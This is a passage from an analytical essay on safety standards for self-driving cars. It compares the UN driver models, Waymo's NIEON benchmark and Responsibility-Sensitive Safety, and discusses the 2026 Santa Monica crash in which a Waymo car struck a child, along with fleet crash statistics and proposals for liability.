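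The volunteers' clean record reflects how the cases were chosen. All 38 were near-crashes, so anyone who reacted late and crashed was left out. But few such people can be missing, because only three of the 685 cut-ins and merges in Olleja and colleagues' initial pool were crashes. Model 1 crashed in three of the 38, though the researchers had already removed many of the less dangerous cases. The volunteers were also not an especially skilled group, as two-thirds of them were under 35. Model 1 therefore seems too slow when another vehicle cuts in quickly.

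The evidence that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too careful is weaker. A careful driver would be expected to brake earlier than an ordinary one, and the model had no crashes. But braking for every drifting vehicle on a motorway would annoy passengers and could surprise the drivers behind. The study has no independent measure of when a careful driver should have braked, so it cannot show exactly when caution becomes excessive.

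### What this means for a pass mark

If officials use Model 1 as the pass mark, they may approve a car that crashes where ordinary attentive people do not. With the Fuzzy Safety Model, they may instead fail a car for a crash that a careful human might not have prevented either. For example, another vehicle might drift slightly, straighten up, and then swerve across two seconds later. The Fuzzy Safety Model would slow at the first drift and avoid the crash, but a careful human might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the swerve.

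A strict pass mark may still be acceptable if regulators want self-driving cars to do better than people. But that would be a different standard from the one in the regulation, and they should choose it openly. The regulation requires a car only to avoid the crashes that the model avoids, not to brake when the model does. A self-driving car that can also steer around the danger could safely brake later. Manufacturers that copied the Fuzzy Safety Model's timing to be sure of passing would probably build cars that brake too often.

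Olleja and colleagues did not take a position on whether regulations should contain driver models. If regulations do contain them, the researchers want the models tested on crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday driving, and they want the modeled driver's reaction to depend on how urgent the situation is. They suggested looking at a model from Waymo that already works this way.

### NIEON and the timing of surprise

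Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one changes course or speed. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that laboratory studies usually measure reaction time from a clear signal, such as a sound or a brake light. Real roads often provide no such signal. A car waiting at a side road may creep forward for several seconds before it is obviously pulling out, so it is hard to say when a driver should have started to react.

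Waymo's researchers measure the driver's response time from the moment the situation becomes surprising, which is when another road user begins to act differently from what the driver expected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as a process in which surprising evidence gradually builds up until the driver accepts that he has to act.

A simplified example shows why this produces no fixed reaction time. Suppose a driver thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the car at the side road will stay where it is, and brakes once he thinks it more likely than not that it will pull out. If the car creeps, each tenth of a second of movement might be twice as likely if it is pulling out as if it is staying put. The odds that it is pulling out then double each time, from 1:99 to 2:99, 4:99 and so on, and pass 1:1 after seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. If the car lurches, each tenth of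 a second of movement might be ten times as likely if it is pulling out, and the odds pass 1:1 after two steps, or 0.2 seconds. The driver is equally attentive in both cases, but he reacts more than three times as fast to the lurch.

A fixed reaction time does not account for this. According to Waymo, traditional methods underestimate how fast human drivers react when events develop quickly and overestimate it when events develop slowly. Model 1 reacts late to fast cut-ins, which fits the first part of that claim.

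For each type of situation, Waymo's researchers write down what a driver would expect at first and what he would have to realise. NIEON does not calculate odds itself. In a rear-end conflict, for example, the driver might expect the car ahead to keep its speed and have to realise that it is braking hard. People follow written guidelines to mark when the first surprising evidence appears and when the evidence is complete. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real drivers, then predicts the response time from the interval between the two marks. Placing these marks takes some judgement, and moving them would change how quickly NIEON reacts.

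Once NIEON reacts, it brakes harder than either UN model, reaching 8.3 metres per second squared in under 0.3 seconds. It can also steer, so the researchers simulate braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right, excluding any swerve that would leave the road or hit something alongside. They took the strength of the braking and steering from what people did in real crashes and near-crashes.

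Other researchers took the idea further in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which describes a simulated driver that keeps revising its expectations and plan as the situation develops. When another vehicle fails to slow for a stop line, for instance, the model's estimate of the chance of a collision rises and surprise accumulates. Like people, the model reacted faster in the more critical of two test situations, but its reaction times varied less. In the more critical situation, about a tenth of the human participants crashed without noticeably reacting, possibly because they were distracted.

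NIEON uses a single response time for each situation, so it produces a single result, even though some real, attentive drivers facing the same danger would avoid it and others would not.

### The fatal crashes in Chandler

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by four Waymo employees including Scanlon and Kusano, compared NIEON with Waymo's system in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. After the researchers excluded crashes that did not suit Waymo's vehicle or its area of operation, they had 72 left.

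The researchers replaced one of the people involved in each crash with Waymo's system, and in some crashes they replaced each side in turn. In 52 simulations, the system replaced the person who caused the conflict by doing something unexpected, such as running a red light. It avoided all of these crashes by not doing the unexpected thing. In another 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. It could not avoid three of these crashes, in which another vehicle hit it from behind. It avoided 20 more without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early when another driver looked likely to turn across its path. In the remaining 16 conflicts it had to brake or swerve hard, and the researchers ran NIEON on these.

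Waymo's system avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The researchers also added up the estimated probability of serious injury in each remaining collision and compared the total with that for the original crashes. By this measure, Waymo's system cut the risk by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) give the same figures in the version of the paper for SAE, an engineering society.

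A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small. The injury results are more consistent, since Waymo's system did better in all six cases that NIEON failed to avoid. But in all six, another driver turned left across the car's path, so they are weak evidence about other emergencies. Waymo's system and NIEON both avoided all seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches.

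Waymo's system did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six cases, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve when the vehicles collided. The researchers made the comparison somewhat harder for their own system by assuming its computers ran unusually slowly. Other assumptions are harder to assess. The researchers used a single reconstruction of each crash, although the records were often incomplete, and most reconstructions left out the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked a swerve or caused a second collision.

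NIEON is also a demanding benchmark in one respect because, as the researchers point out, no real person is always attentive and always reacts in the same way.

### Why the starting speed matters

NIEON may be very undemanding in another respect. Waymo's system drives until the conflict begins, and NIEON then takes over from the same position and at the same speed. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to separate conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance is driving so that conflicts do not arise, for example by slowing early or keeping a good distance. Their test measures only collision avoidance, which is reacting well once a conflict has arisen.

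In one of the Chandler cases, NIEON's estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's system approached at the limit. NIEON started at the same speed as Waymo's system and did not slow to below the speed at which the original driver had hit the other vehicle.

The inherited speed matters much more when a car passes parked vans. Suppose again that a child steps out 12 metres ahead, and that the model has no room to swerve and starts to brake after 0.8 seconds with NIEON's braking strength. The 0.8 seconds is illustrative, because NIEON's actual response time would depend on how the child appeared.

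| Car's speed as the child appears | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops about 3 metres short |
| 20 mph | Hits the child at about 10 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits the child at about 22 mph |
| 30 mph | Hits the child at almost 30 mph |

A self-driving car approaching at 15 mph has to avoid the child altogether to match the model. A car approaching at 30 mph can hit the child at 25 mph and still do better. The test becomes easier the faster a company's cars approach, although the child is in far more danger. The figure Waymo published after the Santa Monica crash appears to come from a comparison of this kind.

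NIEON is still useful because it can show when a car approaches at a sensible speed but reacts late. However, a good result is no evidence that a careful driver would have approached at the same speed.

The UN models share this limit, since each simulation starts from a given speed and gap. The Fuzzy Safety Model can slow down early, but only after another vehicle has started moving towards it. Neither model would slow down for a parked van because of who might be behind it. On a motorway this may not matter much, as there are few places to hide. The UN regulation separately requires the car to anticipate critical situations, so a car can't comply just by matching the models.

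Conflict avoidance was the more important skill in Chandler. Waymo's system faced 36 crashes as the responding driver, excluding three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. It avoided 20 through conflict avoidance alone and 12 through urgent braking or swerving. NIEON provides a benchmark only for urgent braking and swerving, so for the 20, the researchers could compare Waymo's system only with the people in the original crashes, some of whom had been drunk or speeding.

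Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a reference model for conflict avoidance. This model would be harder to build because it would have to choose a speed before anything has happened, which would require estimating the chance that a child is standing behind the van.

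## What may the car assume about people it cannot see or predict?

A car that slows down before anything has happened is acting on assumptions about other people. Its designers can get these assumptions wrong in two ways.

A car that prepared for everything other people could physically do would hardly move. Someone walking along the pavement 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in front of it within a second. A car doing 20 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, so it would have to crawl past every pedestrian. On a motorway even crawling would not help. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car with traffic on every side cannot prevent its neighbours from hitting it, and that the only way to avoid this position is to stay parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles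 in Mixed Traffic* (2018) similarly describes avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision as "neither meaningful nor possible".

Designers can instead make the car assume that everyone follows the rules, but then it will hit some of the people who don't. The girl in *Jackson* should have looked before she crossed, but her mistake did not excuse the driver's speed.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

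The law requires drivers to prepare for behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable. UN Regulation 157 similarly prohibits lane-keeping systems from causing reasonably foreseeable collisions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses a definition from an international vehicle safety standard, under which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

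Illegal behaviour can easily meet this definition. Pedestrians often cross against the lights, so a driver in a busy shopping street should expect some to do so.

Drivers can still rely on other people to take care most of the time. Someone with a green light doesn't need to slow down for every car waiting at the red, because nearly all of those drivers will keep waiting. In *Gadsby*, the judge let a driver rely on the lights in much the same way.

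Drivers have less reason to rely on children to take care. A young child may not notice the car, may misjudge its speed, or may run towards a friend without thinking about traffic. The British draft principles therefore ask for particular care around children. But drivers need not treat every child on a pavement as an emergency, and the girl in *Gadsby*, who was 12, lost her case.

It is harder to say how rare an event must be before a driver can ignore it. Suppose a child runs out once in every million times a car passes a row of parked vehicles. A person who passes ten such rows a day would encounter this about once in 270 years, and could fairly call it a remote possibility. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 100 rows a day would encounter it every three or four days. Each pass is no more dangerous for the fleet than for the person, so the higher frequency alone does not show that the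 fleet's cars should go slower. But the fleet's operator cannot plausibly claim that it never thought of the danger.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers need to express these assumptions as numbers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, proposed a mathematical version of the duty of care called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others fail to give it. They should be careful where they cannot see well, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another one.

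The first rule requires a minimum following distance. RSS does not try to predict what the car in front will do. It assumes that this car might brake at any moment, as hard as some fixed limit allows, and requires the car behind to leave enough room for that. If *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front, the minimum gap is

*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

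or zero if this comes out negative. Here *t* is the response time of the car behind, and *a* is the most it might accelerate before it responds. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The limit on the car in front is *B*, the hardest braking that the car behind has to allow for. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

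One car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The paper proposes that regulators choose the limits, so the values here are only illustrative: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 for the car behind and 8 for the car in front. The gap must then be at least 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on *B*. If the car in front might brake at 10 m/s², the gap grows to 34 metres. If there is no limit on its braking, the car behind must allow for it stopping instantly and stay 54 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. But if the car behind assumes a lower limit and keeps a gap of 29 metres, and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 16 mph while doing everything that RSS requires.

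When the gap becomes too short, the car behind must respond within the response time and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is fairly simple. The car starts with enough room to stop and begins the required response as soon as the gap becomes too short, so it either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking formal proofs, to confirm that cars following this part of RSS do not collide.

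RSS treats sideways movement in a similar way. A situation counts as dangerous only if two vehicles are too close both lengthways and sideways. Each driver's required response depends on which safe distance they lost last. If the vehicles were already too close lengthways and one then drifts across, its driver must stop moving sideways.

In the earlier motorway example, a van doing 45 mph cut in 18 metres ahead of a car doing 67 mph. With the same illustrative values, the safe gap at those speeds is about 86 metres, so under RSS the van driver is responsible for any crash. The UN driver models produce conflicting results on whether a good driver would have avoided this crash, but RSS assigns responsibility without settling that question. The car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another accident. To plan that manoeuvre, it needs a simple prediction that the van will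 carry on as it is.

### Pedestrians and obstructed views

RSS uses smaller limits for pedestrians, along with rules about who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the pedestrian priority on a residential street. Someone standing in the road might start to walk in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the person would cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to keep out of a circle of that radius around the person.

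The rule for a pedestrian waiting at a red light is much more lenient to the car. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and so drive at normal speed. If he steps out, the car must stop if it has room, but it is not responsible for hitting him if there was too little room to stop. This fits badly with a definition of foreseeable behaviour based on how often people do something, since pedestrians often step out on red.

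Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that "I couldn't see him" is often a poor excuse. They require the car to assume that any hidden spot might contain a road user moving at any possible speed, except in situations they define as unreasonable. At a junction where a building blocks the view, for instance, the car may assume that no hidden vehicle is going faster than some limit, but it must edge out slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle within that limit.

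A similar assumption lets a car follow another at a normal distance on a motorway. The car in front may be hiding a stationary vehicle, and its driver may swerve around it at the last moment. At 30 metres per second, a follower who always allowed for this would need a gap of 45 metres, even with very strong braking. Drivers commonly leave much less, according to the paper. RSS lets the follower assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is false, a crash can happen for which nobody is clearly responsible.

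The paper applies this approach to a child behind a parked car, and lets the self-driving car assume she will not jump out. Under this version of RSS, the imaginary company whose cars pass schools at 30 mph could therefore hit a child and bear no responsibility. The paper also proves that no collisions will happen if everyone follows the rules, but the proof covers the hidden child only because the rules require her not to run out.

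Regulators could set a stricter assumption, since RSS allows the limits to vary with the place. A simple calculation shows how the limit they chose would affect the car's safe speed. Suppose that a child comes into view at the side of a van, 1.5 metres from the car's path, and that the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the child needs *T* seconds to reach the car's path, then in the worst case the car would get there at the same moment. The car can stop in time only if its speed, in metres per second, is below 14 × (*T* − 0.5).

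| Assumed speed of the hidden child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow walk) | 1.5 seconds | 31 mph |
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 1 second | 16 mph |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 0.75 seconds | 8 mph |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0.5 seconds | None |

These figures are illustrative, and they ignore the chance that the child runs into the side of the car. A designer who expects slow walkers can let the car pass at the usual urban speed limit. One who must allow for running children cannot let it pass at all unless it reacts faster or keeps farther from the vans. It can pass a possible runner at about 9 mph if it reacts in 0.2 seconds, or at 16 mph with the half-second reaction if it moves another 1.5 metres away. Careful human drivers also move over when there is room, and slow down when there is not.

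### Taking the limits from recorded traffic

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions a self-driving car should make. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian on the pavement. Designers could assume that the pedestrian might jump into the road at any moment, or they could rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard follows the second approach. For each of a set of common situations, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a designer must consider, such as a limit on how fast a pedestrian might move sideways. Further guidance from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values for these assumptions to suit the context and to update them as a situation develops.

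Certad and colleagues tried to get the values from real traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. Their program treated each car in turn as the self-driving car and searched for four of the situations in the standard. In each situation, it recorded how the people nearby moved and took the highest value it found as the limit.

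The highest sideways speed recorded for people walking alongside the car was 0.22 metres per second. For people crossing the road away from a crossing, the highest speed was 8.24 metres per second, or about 18 mph. That is a sprint, so it may come from one unusual person or a recording error. A maximum also tends to rise with longer recordings, so it does not clearly mark the limit of what is reasonable.

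The two limits lead to opposite ways of driving. At 0.22 metres per second, a pedestrian 1.5 metres away would take almost seven seconds to reach the car's path, and the car could ignore him. At 8.24 metres per second, he would take less than a fifth of a second, and no car could pass safely. The first figure is so low partly because it is defined to cover only people whose paths are not expected to meet the car's. Someone who turns to cross the road belongs to the other group, so even with fixed limits the car still has to predict whether a person on the kerb is about to cross.

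Ordinary traffic also contains few emergencies. No vehicle that the researchers recorded ahead of another car braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle. A designer who used this as the limit in RSS would be assuming that drivers never brake hard. Certad and colleagues also left hidden road users for later work, so their study does not cover the parked vans.

### The ethical choice in the limits

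The limits affect who bears a risk and who is delayed to avoid it, even though they look like engineering constants. If the car assumes that a hidden child could be jogging rather than walking briskly, its highest safe speed in the example falls from 16 to 8 mph, which makes the child safer but slows the passengers down. A designer who picks one of these numbers has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much delay the child's safety is worth. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which rewrites part of RSS as a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

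Defenders of formal models can reply that every driver makes such assumptions, and that most people could not say what theirs are. A formal model makes them explicit. IEEE argues that such models make a car's decisions more transparent because engineers can verify them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that stricter limits cover more of what happens on the road but make the car extremely defensive, and they think regulators should set the values.

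This reply is a good answer to the objection that the choice is hidden, provided that a public authority sets the limits and someone publishes them. If a manufacturer chooses them privately, the public learns little from the published formula. The reply also doesn't show that any particular limit is fair, because a proof that a car always respects its limits is equally valid whether or not those limits protect the child.

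Another problem with a model built around responsibility is that companies benefit from rules under which their cars are never to blame, while people outside the car care more about not being hit. The fifth rule helps, since it requires the car to avoid any accident it can. But the car can apply that rule to a hidden child only once she is in view, and by then it may be going too fast to avoid her.

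### The crash in Santa Monica

A Waymo car crashed in almost exactly this situation in Santa Monica in January 2026. The fullest account comes from the NTSB, which had video from the car and from an elementary school's security camera. At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It then turned left, with nobody on board, and drove north past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way.

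The 9-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road behind the next one in the queue, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee assisting the car remotely from Michigan called the emergency services.

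The point of impact shows that the girl, who came from the car's left, had crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, she might have been out of its way, as the girl in *Jackson* would have been.

The official accounts differ slightly. The NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign, while NHTSA describes several double-parked vehicles and says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA also says other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that, according to the police, she crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

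Her behaviour was careless but foreseeable. Children were arriving at the school, and some were getting out of vehicles in the road. Waymo's system had good evidence of this, because it had just dropped someone off there. Yet the assumption in the 2017 version of RSS would have allowed the car to drive on as if no hidden child would run out.

### How much the approach speed mattered

The car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. Waymo's statement does not give the distance at which the girl appeared or the reaction time it assumed for the human driver, but simple arithmetic gives similar results.

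If she appeared 5.1 metres ahead, a human driving at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) who reacted in half a second would travel 3.8 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 1.3 metres, he would hit her at about 14 mph. A machine that reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked equally hard from the same speed would have 3.6 metres left and would hit her at about 6 mph. These values are illustrative, and other combinations would fit Waymo's figures equally well.

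The same assumptions show what would have happened at other speeds. The table gives the speed at which the car hits the girl.

| Approach speed | 0.2-second reaction | 0.5-second reaction | 0.75-second reaction | 1-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 8 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph | 15 mph | 15 mph |
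| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |

Approaching at 17 mph, the human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph, but from 12 mph would have stopped in time. Slowing by 5 mph therefore protects the girl more than replacing the human with a machine that reacts in less than half the time. Approaching at 25 mph, the speed limit there, even the machine would have hit her at about 21 mph.

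The Waymo car could have avoided her with a smaller change. From 15 mph, the speed limit until roughly 12 metres before the crash site, it would have stopped about half a metre short of her with the 0.2-second reaction. A slightly shorter warning distance would remove that margin. But at that speed the car would also have taken longer to reach her, and she was almost across.

The reaction times also show a weakness in the case against Waymo. To stop in time, a driver who needs a full second to react must approach at less than 9 mph, and one who needs three-quarters of a second at little more than 10 mph. The setting in Santa Monica called for more caution than the green light in *Gadsby*, where the judge refused to require 10 mph, but a court still might not require a human driver to pass the queue at 9 mph. A driver who expected a child to appear might react faster than usual, and so could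 pass at a somewhat higher speed.

### Waymo's claim and the regulator's question

Waymo attributed its 14 mph figure to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming the model. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, those words link to the company's 2022 post about NIEON, so NIEON is very probably the source. Because NIEON uses the car's own approach speed, the figure is not evidence that 17 mph was sensible.

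NHTSA's main question, whether the car used "appropriate caution", concerns that speed and the rest of the approach. Its investigators also plan to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at the start and end of the school day, whether the cars keep to the speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact. Even if Waymo's claim is correct, the car may not have used appropriate caution.

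Koopman argues that children ordinarily appear between stopped vehicles at drop-off time, and that any reasonable driver should expect it. He objects to Waymo's statement that the child entered the road "suddenly", since it is unclear how else a pedestrian could appear from behind an SUV. He also suggests that Waymo should perhaps have kept its cars away from schools, because the company was already in trouble over cars passing stopped school buses. He told Axios that a careful human would have adjusted to the chaos of the drop-off or taken another route.

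Koopman contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the speed limit and brakes only when a collision is imminent. The Waymo car was going 8 mph below the limit, so this description may be unfair. The car may have slowed because of the school or have been picking up speed after the turn. Koopman admits he does not know whether Waymo's cars adapt to such situations, but he gives the company no credit for anything it has not claimed.

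Waymo could settle part of this by publishing its video. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that it should, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras recorded her getting out, or her feet beneath the SUV, the car had more warning than Waymo's account implies.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies self-driving cars, partly defended Waymo in KQED. He pointed out that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving near schools, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports his second point. But his defence compares the car with drivers who speed past schools, which a careful and competent driver would not do.

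The investigations appear to be unfinished. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026 and does not seem to have announced a result. The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March, and in September its page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. The agency intends to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol have also reviewed the crash with Waymo.

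American states have largely replaced this kind of judgement with a fixed rule for school buses. Drivers must generally stop for a bus that is picking up or dropping off children, whether or not they can see a child. Waymo's cars have broken this rule repeatedly. By November 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases since the start of the school year, according to KQED, though Riggs found that the cars were not entirely to blame in all of them. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

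## Is a careful human the right standard for a machine?

A fleet of self-driving cars can keep passing stopped school buses illegally and still injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. People disagree about whether a good overall record makes up for doing things a careful person would not do. Some also think that a machine with quick reactions and sensors on every side should have to drive better than any human.

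### Liability for each crash

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". Anyone hurt by a self-driving car could then sue its manufacturer for negligent driving, as they would sue a human driver. The court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired human would have done in the same situation, and the manufacturer would pay only if the car did worse.

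This would make claims simpler. Under product law, the injured person usually has to argue about the car's design, which may require a long dispute between experts over its software. Under the proposal, he would need to show only that the car drove badly and that this caused his injury. The manufacturer would keep the ordinary defences, so a court could reduce the damages of a pedestrian who had also been careless, as in *Jackson*. American states could keep regulating driving while the federal government regulates equipment.

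On this view, averages can hide both negligence and unfairness. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets save many lives, but the deaths follow a pattern that the company could find and correct, and a human who drove that way would be liable.

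An average can also make the software seem safer than it is if the cars have better brakes. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving one of these cars would be safer than the software. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" because the better equipment makes up for the worse driving.

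### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence for judging by averages comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash record online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages.

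| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures cover all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, careful or not. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the injury figures, it also adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police.

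Analysts had reservations about an earlier version of these figures, which covered 220 million miles. According to Quartz, they pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that the worst crashes are too rare to provide a large sample. Critics also wanted more studies from outside the company.

One such study is *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of Waymo's crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies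 do not publish their mileage, so nobody can work out their crash rates.

Both sets of figures show Waymo's cars crashing less than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ widely. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets that its cars use. Teoh and colleagues' figure comes from police reports across the whole urban area. Even compared with the lower figure, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. Anyone quoting a percentage should say which human drivers the cars are being compared with.

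Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a real benefit of a car without a driver, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives. The benefit also disappears if the empty cars add enough traffic to cause more crashes.

### Comparing Waymo with careful drivers

None of these figures compares Waymo with a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

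A rough calculation still shows how dangerous careless driving would have to be for careful drivers to be as safe as Waymo's cars. Waymo puts the rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in its cities and 0.67 for its own cars. If people drive a fifth of their miles drunk, tired or distracted, and match Waymo's 0.67 over the rest, their rate over the careless fifth would have to be about 16 per million, or 24 times as high. If the careless share were two-fifths, the careless rate would still have to be about 13 times as high.

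Drunk drivers may be that dangerous, but tired or distracted drivers probably are not. Waymo's cars therefore probably have fewer injury crashes than careful drivers do on the same streets. This is only an estimate, and it depends on Waymo's figure for human drivers.

The record also gives little support to the fear that Waymo's cars shift risk onto people outside them. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, about as much as for everyone else. The IIHS study found only three cyclist crashes, so its estimate of the cyclist crash rate ranges widely, from about 60% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Neither source reports separately on children near schools, so the totals could hide a problem there.

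### Can a good record excuse a bad crash?

Supporters of the statistical view accept that a self-driving fleet will sometimes injure people whom a human driver would not have hit. They consider this acceptable because the fleet would prevent many more injuries. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should already be on the road. Supporters argue that waiting for safer cars leads to deaths that these cars would have prevented.

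The imaginary fleet described earlier injures 40 pedestrians a year where average drivers would have injured 100. Suppose a careful human would have avoided 15 of those 40 crashes. Banning the fleet would still mean 60 more injuries a year, so the statistical view gives a good reason to let it operate.

But the company can still be held liable for the 15 crashes if the fleet is allowed to operate. If courts would have blamed the human drivers for 70 of their 100 crashes, the company would lose about a fifth as many claims as the drivers it replaced. It could pay these claims and still have lower costs, unless juries award much larger sums against companies than against individuals. Paying them would also give it a reason to fix whatever caused the crashes.

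The case is harder when the company cannot fix a failure without making something else worse. Perhaps a change to the software would prevent the 15 injuries but cause 25 others. The company should then leave the software alone, and supporters of the statistical view may say that it has done nothing wrong. Widen and Koopman would still make it pay. This seems fair, since the 15 people suffer for a design that benefits everyone else, and the company can spread the cost over all its passengers.

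Liability does not address unsafe driving that harms no one. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, no injured person can bring a claim, and the incident does not appear in crash statistics. Only a regulator who looks at how the car drives will deal with it.

### The case for a higher standard

*Automated vehicles* reports that some respondents to the British government's call for evidence thought even a careful and competent human was too low a standard, given what self-driving cars can do. They thought it might also make the public less willing to accept the cars. Others pointed out that people expect rail and aviation to be far safer than private driving. The 80 responses came mostly from organisations, so they are a poor guide to how many people hold these views.

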